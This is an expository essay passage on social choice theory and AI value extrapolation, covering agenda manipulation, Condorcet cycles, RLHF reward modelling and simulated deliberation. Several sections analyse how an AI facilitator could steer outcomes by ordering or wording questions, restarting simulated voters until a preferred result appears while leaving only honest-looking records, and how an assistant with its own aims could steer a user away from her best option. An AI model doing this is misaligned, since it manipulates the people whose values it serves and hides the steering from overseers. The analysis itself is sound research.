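To get the proposition accepted, the facilitator first asks about everything in the set that implies it. These answers are consistent, so they all stand, and the proposition follows. To get it rejected, the facilitator starts with the set that implies its negation. In the example, the majority's answers to p and q imply "both", but its answer to the direct question about both freedoms implies the opposite.

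The condition also applies to a single mind. In an example from List, a person finds it plausible that young people should be free to choose their own plans after school, and that this would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. They also find it plausible that national service reduces youth crime, and that it is justifiable if it does. This person will reject national service if they consider freedom first and accept it if they consider crime first. People can avoid this by making their views consistent and accepting everything that follows from them.

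Groups generally can't protect themselves in this way. List proves that if a method gives all voters equal weight and counts votes the same way on every question, it can't always both answer every question and give the same result in every order. This holds even if every voter is consistent, as Ada, Bo and Cem are. So even if an extrapolation removed every contradiction from each person's values, the combined result could still depend on the order of the questions.

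A group can avoid contradictory results if it is willing to leave questions unanswered. With *m* different questions, it is enough to accept only answers that have the support of more than

(*m* − 1)/*m*

of the voters. For three questions this is more than two-thirds, so Ada, Bo and Cem would settle nothing. For ten questions it is more than 90 percent. Yudkowsky's requirement of strong agreement would have a similar effect, and a similar cost, since the default would stand wherever people failed to agree.

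Fixing the order in advance would stop the facilitator from choosing it, but voters might still have a reason to lie. Suppose the order is p, both, q, which normally gives Bo's result. If Cem cares most about having children, Cem can falsely say yes to both freedoms. Ada also says yes, so "both" passes, and Cem gets unlimited children along with the unlimited lifespans Cem opposes. List shows that under majority voting, no single voter can gain from such a lie if every order would give the same result.

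### How far a fixed list of questions can lead

The facilitator has less freedom with a fixed list of questions than in a value space, where a chain of majority votes can reach almost any outcome. In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) prove that a consistent set of answers is a possible result exactly when no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. None of the six orders leads to granting neither freedom, because that result agrees with the majority only in rejecting "both", while granting unlimited lifespans alone agrees with the majority on that question and on p.

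How much this limits the facilitator depends on the kind of question. Suppose Ada, Bo and Cem have ten units to divide between science, exploration and art. Ada wants 4, 4 and 2, Bo wants 4, 2 and 4, and Cem wants 2, 4 and 4. The facilitator asks questions such as "Should science get at least three units?" For each purpose, a majority wants four units, which adds up to twelve, two more than they have. Whatever the order of the questions, each purpose gets between two and four units, so the facilitator decides only where to cut two units.

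Nehring and colleagues define a counterpart to McKelvey's result for finite lists of questions, in which slight inconsistencies are enough to make either answer to every question possible. They find that this happens when voters rank options in pairs, but not when they divide resources or select committees. A facilitator could therefore gain power by asking Ada, Bo and Cem to compare whole divisions of the ten units instead of asking about each purpose separately.

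### Overruling everyone

Binding answers can also produce a result that every voter rejects. In another of List's examples, a government has three members. Each wants to increase spending on a different pair from education, health care and defense, and none wants to raise taxes. They all agree that increasing all three kinds of spending would require raising taxes.

If they vote on spending first, all three spending increases pass by two votes to one, and a tax increase follows although everyone opposes it. If they vote on taxes first, they unanimously reject a tax increase, and whichever spending increase comes last has to fail.

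*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) identifies when earlier majority answers can force a group to overrule a unanimous view. The result depends on minimal contradictions, which are sets of answers that conflict but would be consistent if any one answer were removed. If no minimal contradiction contains more than three answers, the group can never overrule a unanimous view, because at most two earlier majority answers are enough to force any later one. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who accepts both earlier answers and, being consistent, also accepts what follows from them.

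The government's contradiction has four members: three spending increases and no tax increase. Three majorities need not have any voter in common, so the spending increases can require a tax increase that no voter supports. If minimal contradictions never have more than two members, the order of the questions doesn't matter. For example, it doesn't matter when the questions are whether people may live to at least 100, at least 200, and so on.

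The five-vote path through the triangle is another case of a group overruling all its members. If its answers are binding, they imply that (2.9, 10.5) is better than the default of (1, 1), although all three voters think the opposite. Putting the default to the vote last would normally protect the default, but here the earlier answers have already settled that comparison. Nehring and colleagues show that for rankings, some orders of asking always respect unanimous views, but for many other kinds of question, no order does.

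### Choosing which propositions to put

The facilitator has more power if it can also choose the questions. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. Two of the three members disagree, so the chair drops that question and asks two others.

| Question | First member | Second member | Third member | Majority |
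|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (dropped) | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Would growth cause inflation? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The answers to the two new questions together imply that prices will rise.

A facilitator can use the same method to deny Ada, Bo and Cem both freedoms. It asks whether the society should rule out each of these combinations:

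- Both freedoms. Bo and Cem say yes.
- Unlimited lifespans with limits on children. Ada and Cem say yes.
- Unlimited children with limits on lifespans. Ada and Bo say yes.

The only combination left is to grant neither freedom, although all three people want at least one. The method works because each of the other combinations has only one supporter, so the other two people are willing to rule it out.

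More generally, if no complete combination of answers has majority support, a facilitator that can word its questions freely can reach any combination. With an odd number of voters, it needs at most three questions. It sorts the combinations it doesn't want into at most three groups, so that fewer than half the voters hold a view in any one group, and asks the voters to rule out one group at a time. With ten yes-or-no matters, it would be surprising if most people agreed on one of the 1,024 combinations. The limits on a fixed list of questions therefore offer little protection if the facilitator writes the list, although questions that ruled out hundreds of combinations at once would look suspicious.

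Dietrich asks whether any voting rule could be immune to this kind of manipulation. He considers rules that always give a complete and consistent set of answers, and defines three kinds of immunity:

- *Basic* immunity means that changing the agenda never reverses the answer to a question that is on both the old and the new agenda.
- *Full* immunity also protects conclusions that merely follow from the answers.
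- *Focal* immunity protects only conclusions that every voter accepts, including implied ones.

When an agenda has more than one question, a rule can have full immunity only if one voter dictates every answer or the result ignores the voters altogether. Basic immunity is sometimes easier to achieve. For example, a rule could grant each of the two freedoms only if everyone accepts that freedom. But with Ada, Bo and Cem, this rule would grant neither, although all three agree that people should have at least one, so it lacks focal immunity. Dietrich proves that any rule that has both basic and focal immunity and respects complete unanimity is a dictatorship on almost every agenda. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and nested agendas, such as the questions about living to 100 or 200.

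These theorems require immunity for every possible combination of voters' views. They don't show how often real views would give a facilitator an opening.

### Precedent and reopened questions

Courts that follow precedent also let earlier answers bind later ones. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered whether juries in state criminal trials must be unanimous. Five of the nine justices thought the Constitution required unanimity in federal trials, and eight thought the same rule had to apply to federal and state trials. Together these views imply that state juries must be unanimous, but only four justices accepted that conclusion. Justice Lewis Powell was the fifth vote for unanimity in federal trials, but he alone thought the states could follow a different rule.

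The Court counted votes on the conclusion and allowed state juries to convict without unanimity, a decision it overruled in 2020. If binding precedents had already established that federal juries must be unanimous and that the same rule applies to the states, the states would have lost. If precedent had instead established that state juries need not be unanimous and that state and federal rules must match, federal juries would not have needed to be unanimous either.

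Strict precedent can make the meaning of a constitution depend on which case arrives first. Judges can avoid this by following precedent less strictly, but their decisions may then contradict each other. A court can tolerate some contradictions because each case still ends in a ruling. An AI that had to act on all its answers together would find contradictions harder to tolerate. It might also have far more control over the order of its questions than judges or litigants have over the order of cases.

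A new answer could instead override earlier ones. List mentions this rule but does not analyze it. Suppose Ada, Bo and Cem have accepted p and q, and then reject "both". The new answer stands, so they must withdraw either p or q. Each has majority support, so the votes don't determine which one to withdraw. If the facilitator chooses, it can produce either Bo's result or Cem's.

The group could vote again on whichever answer it had withdrawn, but the same majority would restore it, and the group would have to withdraw another. Unless someone changes their mind, this can continue forever, as in a majority cycle among options, and the result depends on when the voting stops. Reopening questions is more useful if voters learn from seeing what their answers lead to. For example, Bo might decide that there is room for both freedoms after all, and the majority's answers would then be consistent.

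## Who casts the votes when an AI extrapolates values

McKelvey's theorem is about people who vote on pairs of options. To apply it to an AI that extrapolates values, one has to say who or what is voting, and to show that the process is close enough to a committee's. The argument needs five premises:

1. The AI settles conflicts between values by pairwise majority vote, or by something similar.
2. The possible outcomes differ in two or more dimensions.
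3. The facilitator chooses each comparison.
4. The facilitator can predict the answers.
5. Nobody compares the final outcome with the default.

If all five premises hold, the facilitator can usually lead the voters to almost any outcome. Few people would deny that possible futures differ in many dimensions. Whether the other four premises hold depends on the design, and partly on whether the voters are many people or several considerations within one mind.

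### Counting people or weighing their wishes

The premise about majority voting is the weakest. Yudkowsky writes that coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote". In his example, a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, self-contradictory one among 60 percent. Arbital adds that animal-rights activists shouldn't need to seize control of an extrapolation to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it.

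Weighing strength in this way can block the path through the triangle. Suppose the AI measures each voter's dissatisfaction by squared distance from their ideal point and prefers whichever option has the smaller total. For A, B and C, the default of (1, 1) has a total of 22. The facilitator's first proposal, (2.9, 2.9), has a total of about 36, so it fails, although B and C prefer it. The total for any option is

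21.33 + 3*d*²

where *d* is its distance from (1.33, 1.33), the average of the three ideal points. Only options within 0.47 units of that average can replace the default, and each successful proposal has to be closer to it than the last. Totals are numbers, and numbers can't form a cycle, however many dimensions there are.

But the AI would need a common scale for different people's wishes, and whoever sets that scale has another kind of power. If the AI counted B's dissatisfaction three times as heavily, the best outcome would move to (2.4, 0.8). Designers who could not agree on a scale might go back to majority voting, which only requires each person to say which of two outcomes they prefer.

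Developers already turn people's votes into scores when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, which scores every response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied, scores can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. When there is a cycle, the scores must disagree with the majority on at least one pair, and the choice of comparisons can determine which pair.

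The usual formula for the share of people who prefer *x* to *y*, given scores *r*, is

*e*^*r*(*x*) / (*e*^*r*(*x*) + *e*^*r*(*y*))

Suppose Ada's, Bo's and Cem's rankings of plans for the lifeless planets are equally common in a large population. The developers ask people to compare settling with studying, and studying with preserving, but never settling with preserving. Two-thirds prefer settling to studying, and two-thirds prefer studying to preserving, so settling's score has to be ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than studying's, and studying's has to be higher than preserving's by the same amount. The scores then imply that 80 percent of people prefer settling to preserving, but two-thirds actually prefer preserving. Leaving out a different pair would put a different plan on top. If the developers collected all three comparisons equally often, the three scores would be equal.

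A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, models pairwise preferences directly and trains the AI to give responses that do well against any alternative. Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, this method gives the Condorcet winner when one exists and a random mixture of at least three responses when none does. With Ada's, Bo's and Cem's rankings, it would recommend each plan a third of the time. That may be fair when a chatbot answers a question that many users ask, but a civilization can decide only once whether to settle an untouched planet.

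### Rehearsing an agenda on simulated voters

A facilitator need not control the agenda. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. No central agent decides which candidate statements compete. The agents can write their own, and each agent ranks all the candidates. The platform then picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares every pair by majority and resolves cycles according to the strength of the majorities.

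If the facilitator both chooses the questions and runs the simulated voters, it hardly needs to predict their answers. It can ask the questions, look at the result, restart the voters and try a different order. With Ada, Bo and Cem, it would need to try at most three agendas to get the plan it wanted. The restarted voters would not remember the earlier attempts, and a record of the last run would contain only honest answers to one series of questions.

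Repeating the same agenda could also work if the simulated people sometimes answer differently. An outcome that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in twenty runs.

This can go wrong even if the facilitator has no preferences about the outcome. Suppose it runs many agendas and keeps the one whose result wins the most support in the final vote. It would favor the six-vote path to (−5, −1), which ends with a unanimous vote, over an agenda that ends near the center of the triangle with a two-to-one vote.

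Predicting a simulated voter is different from predicting the person it represents. On the HABERMOLT platform, agents write some opinions from what they remember about a user and others after interviewing the user on the topic. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on interviews. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. There were only 33 interview-based opinions, but the results suggest that the language model's tendencies were replacing some of what made users different.

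Simulated voters who are more alike than the people they represent would produce fewer majority cycles. A facilitator could then truthfully report that its simulated voters had a Condorcet winner when the actual population had none.

The remaining premise is that nobody compares the final outcome with the default. If the simulated voters had to choose between (−5, −1) and (1, 1), they would unanimously restore the default. But designers may have reasons to avoid outside checks. According to Arbital, one aim of coherent extrapolated volition is to avoid tempting programmers to take over the future, and letting someone check the result could undermine that aim. People today might also be unable to understand a long-distance extrapolation. Extrapolated people could understand it, but the facilitator would be running them too.

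### How often majorities of people cycle

National elections provide the largest body of evidence on how often people's preferences produce majority cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys of about 424,000 people from 253 elections in 59 countries. They turned each respondent's ratings of parties or candidates into a ranking and compared every pair. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did so in one of the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups. Five of the 8,099 possible groups of three parties or candidates (0.06 percent) formed a cycle.

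Barbaro and Kurella also cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that beat every other party. But every election had at least one party that no other party beat, so the finding does not suggest that cycles are common either.

One-dimensional politics cannot explain these results, because Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions to describe voters' ratings in 34 percent of elections and three in another 49 percent. They argue that left-right ideology still shapes preferences strongly enough to prevent cycles. Of any three parties, people seldom rank the middle one last.

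Even very close contests rarely produce a cycle. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD led the Greens by 8. Reversing both results would create a cycle. But only about 5 percent of respondents ranked the Greens above the VVD and the VVD above D66, the one ranking that counts toward both reversals, so small random changes in the sample would almost never produce a cycle.

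These figures are less informative about a facilitator that can invent options. Suppose a survey asked A, B and C to compare (1, 1) with each of their ideal points. (1, 1) would beat all three, but (2.9, 2.9), which was not in the survey, beats (1, 1). Likewise, a party that beats its eight rivals might still lose to a platform that no party has proposed.

Legislators can propose new options, and researchers have reported cycles in legislatures. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists Riker's argument that amendments to a US agricultural spending bill formed a cycle in 1953, along with cases from the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Scholars chose these cases because they seemed to contain cycles, so the cases do not show how often cycles happen.

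Even a low rate of cycles may be enough for a facilitator that can search for them. Ten yes-or-no matters give 1,024 possible futures and about 178 million groups of three. If 0.06 percent of these groups formed cycles, as in Barbaro and Kurella's elections, the facilitator would have about 110,000 to choose from. The true rate for value questions could be much higher or lower.

The facilitator could also search among close contests. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers a large number of voters who rank *k* options at random. If every pairwise contest is almost tied, the probability of a Condorcet winner is close to

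*k* / 2^(*k* − 1)

When the contests are close, the chance of a Condorcet winner among three options is 75 percent, so a cycle occurs a quarter of the time, compared with about 9 percent when the contests need not be close. With ten options, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to 2 percent. But the Dutch survey shows that close contests among real voters can produce cycles much less often.

Finding a cycle would not by itself let the facilitator reach an extreme outcome. A large population without separate camps tends to have a small yolk, so moving far from the center would take a very long series of votes.

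Research on training language models gives a more pessimistic estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This remains true if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. Even with three responses, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

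Real people don't rank responses at random, and their reasons often overlap. When some responses are more popular than others, how quickly cycles become likely as responses are added may also depend on the number of people, so the theorem does not show how many responses would produce a cycle among billions.

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models, look more orderly. According to *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection, although the models as a whole did not form a consistent ranking. But these comparisons combine preferences across many prompts, so they can't show whether the possible answers to a single question about values would form a cycle.

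### Considerations as voters

One person's conflicting considerations could also act like voters. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May used an experiment to argue that utility theory can't even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner was the best of the three in one quality (intelligence, looks or wealth), second best in another and worst in the third. Seventeen students made circular choices, each time picking the partner who was better in two of the three qualities.

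This is what would happen if intelligence, looks and wealth each had one vote. But each student made each choice only once, so some may have changed their minds between questions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that counting cycles this way can't distinguish inconsistent preferences from preferences that vary over time.

In their example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always chooses the place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices look circular, but they are consistent on any given day.

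The professor's rankings on the three days follow the same pattern as those of Ada, Bo and Cem. An AI that simulated her many times and recorded her most frequent answer to each question would create a majority cycle, even though her preferences aren't cyclic on any one day. It could avoid this by asking all the questions on the same simulated day, but then it would have to choose the day.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested for real inconsistency with a stricter condition. If someone always has a consistent ranking, even one that changes from day to day, the probabilities of their choices must satisfy

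*P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) − *P*(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1

For the professor, the left side is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone who chose *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 90 percent of the time, but *x* over *z* only 70 percent of the time, would score 1.1 and fail. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to data from more than twenty studies of people and animals, including some designed to produce cycles. They found violations around 5 percent of the time, about as often as chance would produce. This is good evidence that individual preferences are usually consistent at any moment, at least for the gambles and simple choices that psychologists tend to study.

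A procedure for comparing options can still turn a person's uncertainty into cycles. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, consider someone who compares two uncertain options by imagining one possible result of each and choosing the option with the better result. They prove that the chance of a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30 percent. An AI that simulated each future only once per comparison would follow much the same procedure.

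Cycles seem to be more common when each criterion has its own vote. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the measures in a test of language models as voters. On questions about formal logic, for example, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. With one vote for each measure, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one.

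Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if it had at least one cycle among the 23 models. Those models form 1,771 groups of three for every set of measures, so the chance that a typical group cycled was much lower than 51 in 57. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which rules out cycles.

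*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a similar contrast in artificial elections built from twelve kinds of rankings, including sports results and music charts. Overall, 86 percent of the elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent did when the voters were indicators of the quality of life in different cities. These indicators conflict because large cities tend to have both more hospitals and more pollution. Each election had 30 votes, so ties may explain why some had no Condorcet winner.

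Criteria produce more cycles than people do, perhaps because voters have usually weighed several criteria before choosing, while a single criterion represents only one side of a conflict. A mind with only a few considerations can also have a large yolk. But instead of holding votes, a mind can give each reason a weight and add the weights up. No cycle can then arise, for the same reason that the totals in the triangle could not form one.

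### Moral theories as delegates

Adding up reasons is harder for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Some theories only rank options. Others also specify how much better one option is than another, but they may use scales that nobody knows how to compare. In 2016, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating this as a voting problem, and a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), his book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is based on the same idea. Each theory votes with a weight equal to the person's *credence* in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be true.

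MacAskill favors the Borda rule over pairwise majority. Each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and those points are multiplied by the person's credence in the theory. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he says his main reason is that Borda, unlike most voting methods, satisfies a condition he calls Updating Consistency, which requires that becoming more confident in a theory not make the result worse according to that theory.

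Borda scores can't form a cycle, but they depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in a theory that ranks X above Y and 40 percent in one that ranks Y above X. With only these two options, X wins 60 points to 40. The facilitator now adds Z, which both theories rank below Y. The first theory ranks the options X, Y, Z, and the second ranks them Y, Z, X.

| Option | Points from the first theory | Points from the second theory | Total |
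|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Z | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Y now wins, although both theories still rank X and Y as they did before. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of their 57 subjects. In one, adding a Llama-2 model to the list moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude-3-Opus. So a facilitator that could not benefit from the order of the questions might still benefit from adding options that nobody wants.

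*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops another proposal, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. It models one person's moral uncertainty as a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes, suggest new options and agree on compromises. They then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this *proportional chances voting* and recommend it partly because it protects minorities.

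Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that pigs matter too but clams hardly do, 10 percent that all animals matter, and 20 percent that eating pork is always wrong. She would choose the pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely, the linguine if she chose the option most likely to be permissible, and probably the curry if she took account of how much is at stake under each theory. A pairwise majority vote weighted by credence has no cycle here. Linguine beats curry by 70 percent to 10, since the remaining theory ranks those two equally, and at worst ties with the pie. A small number of theories makes a cycle possible but not inevitable.

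The lottery makes an agenda less reliable, but does not necessarily stop the agenda setter. If A, B and C were equally weighted theories, each proposal on the five-vote path would have a two-thirds chance of passing, so all five would pass at the first attempt only 13 percent of the time. But a facilitator that could repeat each motion until it passed would need only seven and a half votes on average to complete the path, and could even pass proposals that only one of the three theories supported. Newberry and Ord avoid this problem by assuming that the decision and its options are given. They leave the choice of motions to common sense, but an extrapolating AI would need a more definite rule.

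Bargaining with a lottery as the fallback has another weakness when the delegates represent people. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if the delegates fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose also that 1 percent of people want a future that is 100 times as bad for everyone else as the future everyone else wants is good. If the good future is worth 1 to the 99 percent, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 to them. They would then give up almost anything to avoid the lottery, so the 1 percent could demand control of the whole future.

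Replacing majority voting doesn't always prevent a series of choices from making everything worse, either. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that a person who follows the theory they find most likely can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory they find at all plausible, than the opposite choices would have been. He finds that the Borda rule and several other methods share this problem. The person would notice it only by evaluating the whole series, just as A, B and C would have to compare the end of the path with its start.

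### Does discussion remove cycles?

Extrapolated people would have had time to talk to one another, which might make their preferences less likely to cycle. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people would influence each other, instead of extrapolating each person "alone in a padded cell". In 2003, John Dryzek and Christian List argued that discussion can help people agree on what an issue is about, even if they still disagree about what to do. If everyone arranges the options along the same dimension after talking, their preferences can become single-peaked, as in the median voter theorem, and majority cycles disappear.

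Suppose Ada, Bo and Cem agree that the question is how much people should disturb the lifeless planets. Studying then lies between preserving and settling. Ada's and Bo's rankings already fit this order. Cem's would fit if Cem moved studying into second place, and that change would make studying the Condorcet winner.

They might instead agree that the question is how much people would learn. If people would learn more from settling the planets than from preserving them, but less than from devoting them to research, settling would be the middle option. Bo would have to move it up to second place, and it would win. With these three rankings, whichever option the shared dimension puts in the middle becomes the Condorcet winner. A facilitator that suggested the dimension could therefore both remove the cycle and choose the result.

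There is some evidence that discussion has this effect. In 2013, List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answer questions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same dimension. This share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that people had thought less about beforehand. The increase makes cycles less likely, but different briefing materials might have led participants to a different dimension.

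In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a computer model to identify a possible drawback of deliberation. Groups of 3 to 99 simulated people start with random rankings of three options. They take turns announcing their rankings, and after each announcement everyone else shifts their own ranking toward the speaker's, by an amount that depends on the speaker's influence. After up to five rounds, a pairwise majority vote determines the group's ranking.

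Discussion almost eliminated cycles. Fewer than 0.001 percent of the observations came from runs in which the group's final preferences were incoherent. But the final ranking was much closer to the first speaker's original preferences. On a scale where 100 is the greatest possible distance between two rankings, speaking first brought the result 21.7 points closer on average, while having the most influence brought it only 2.4 points closer. In groups of 51, the second speaker gained 10.5 points compared with the last, the third gained 4.8, and the fourth gained 1.5, but order made no difference after that.

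Rafiee Rad and colleagues call this *anchoring*. In people it often results from psychological biases, but the simulated participants had none. Only the first speaker announces an original opinion. The second has already moved toward the first before speaking, and each later announcement passes on some of that influence. Groups with more anchoring also tended to end with preferences closer to a slightly looser form of single-peakedness, in which people may be indifferent between their top options. Some of the order that discussion creates may therefore come from people following whoever spoke first.

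The first speaker's advantage depends on how easily people change their minds. It fell from 21.7 points to 4.7 when participants gave their own views at least as much weight as anyone else's. Influence also mattered more in very small groups. Among three participants, the most influential one ended up closest to the result, or tied for closest, in 64 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent for the first speaker. The small-group case may be more relevant to a few considerations within one mind.

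The model leaves out the exchange of reasons, which many theorists consider the most important part of deliberation. Rafiee Rad and colleagues expect anchoring to persist even when participants exchange reasons, because the first arguments could influence them more than later ones. They suggest splitting participants into small groups, each with its own first speaker, but have not yet tested this. An AI that simulated such discussions would still have to decide who belonged to each group and who spoke first.

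## Steering one person whose preferences are consistent

A facilitator who questions only one person, whose preferences are consistent, cannot build McKelvey's chain. If she prefers *y* to *x* and *z* to *y*, she also prefers *z* to *x*. She therefore prefers each option she accepts to all the earlier ones, and no series of questions can lead her to an option she likes less than the default. If she also knows her preferences in full, her favorite option wins whatever order the questions come in, as long as it is on the agenda.

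But people who fully knew their preferences would not need them extrapolated. Someone who learns what she wants by answering questions can reach different conclusions depending on which questions she is asked, even if her underlying preferences are consistent and never change.

### Choosing between groups of options

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model an AI assistant that helps a user choose from a list but has its own aim, which could be profit or something more public-spirited, such as safety. Each option has one value to the user and another to the assistant. The assistant knows only its own values, and the user doesn't know hers at the start.

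The conversation has four steps:

1. The assistant divides the options into groups.
2. The user learns the average value of each group to her. She learns the value of a single option only if it forms a group by itself.
3. She picks the group with the highest average. If there is a tie, she picks the one the assistant prefers.
4. The assistant divides that group in turn, and they continue until she picks a group with one option in it.

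A restaurant assistant does something like this when it asks whether the user wants a casual dinner or fine dining.

Suppose Dee is considering four plans for a lifeless planet. If she knew everything about them, she would value a nature reserve at 10, a research station at 6, a settlement at 5 and a mine at 1. The average is 5.5. The assistant can ask about one plan at a time, in the form "Do you want this plan, or something else?"

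| First question | Value of the plan | Average of the other three | Dee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve or something else? | 10 | 4.00 | reserve |
| Station or something else? | 6 | 5.33 | station |
| Settlement or something else? | 5 | 5.67 | something else |
| Mine or something else? | 1 | 7.00 | something else |

An assistant can steer Dee to the research station by asking the second question. She compares 6 with 5.33, chooses honestly, and never learns that "something else" included a plan worth 10 to her.

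No series of questions can lead her to the settlement or the mine. The average of any set of options is a weighted average of the averages of its groups, so the best group is always at least as good as the set it came from. If *S*₀ is the full list, *S*₁ the group she picks first, and so on until she picks option *j* alone, then

*v*(*S*₀) ≤ *v*(*S*₁) ≤ … ≤ *v*(*j*)

where *v* is the average value to her. The final option is therefore worth at least the average of the whole list. Conversely, if an option is worth at least that average, the other options together average no more than it does, and she will take it when the assistant sets it against all of them. An assistant that knows her values can therefore get any option at or above the average with a single question, and can never get an option below it.

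This limit is much tighter than in McKelvey's theorem, where a chain of votes can leave everyone worse off. How much it protects her depends on the list of possible futures, because if most of them are bad, an outcome can be better than average and still be very poor. Suppose that of 100 possible futures, one is worth 100 to her, one is worth 2 and the rest are worth nothing. The average is 1.02, so the assistant can steer her to the future worth 2.

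A facilitator that writes the list can also lower the average. If it adds a fifth plan that Dee values at 0, the average of all five falls to 4.4. The facilitator can now steer her to the settlement, because she values it at 5 and the other four plans average 4.25.

### When the assistant has to guess

The order of the questions matters most when the assistant doesn't know the user's values. If it first asks Dee about the settlement, she refuses, but the assistant can still steer her to the station because the remaining three plans average 5.67. If it first asks about the mine instead, she refuses, and the remaining three average 7. Only the reserve, her favorite, is worth that much to her, so she will end with it whatever the assistant asks next. Each time she turns down a poor option, the average of what remains goes up and the assistant can steer her less.

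An assistant with a fixed plan of questions can therefore do arbitrarily badly by its own standards. Suppose the first three of four options are each worth 100 to the assistant and the fourth is worth 1. The user values them at 0, 1, 0 and 3, an average of 1, so the assistant could have steered her to the second option. If it opens with the first, she refuses, the average of the remaining options rises to 1.33, and she ends with the fourth, which gives the assistant 1 instead of 100. Any fixed plan can fail this way for some set of user values, whatever question it starts with.

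The assistant can do better by choosing its opening question at random. Banchio and colleagues prove that the best random policy opens by offering a single option against all the rest, and that no more elaborate question improves the guarantee. If π*ᵢ* is the value of option *i* to the assistant, π*ₙ* is the value of its least favorite, and *pᵢ* is the probability of opening with option *i*, the assistant chooses the probabilities so that

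*pᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) π*ₙ* / π*ᵢ*

is the same for every option it might open with. In the example it opens with each of the first three options a third of the time, which guarantees it an expected 34 percent of what it could have had if it had known the user's values. In general, with *n* options, the guaranteed share is more than

1/(*n* − 1)

and no policy can guarantee a larger share in every case. For 1,024 possible futures this is about a tenth of a percent. It is only a worst-case guarantee, and an assistant with even a rough idea of the user's values might do far better. A facilitator that could simulate her would hardly need to guess.

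In an article for Bocconi, his university, Banchio compares the fixed plan to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He concludes that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, which bears on calls for transparency. The fragility is a problem for the assistant, however, and may be an advantage for the user. (Randomness could also protect the user, if someone other than the assistant controlled it.)

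### Where the model stops

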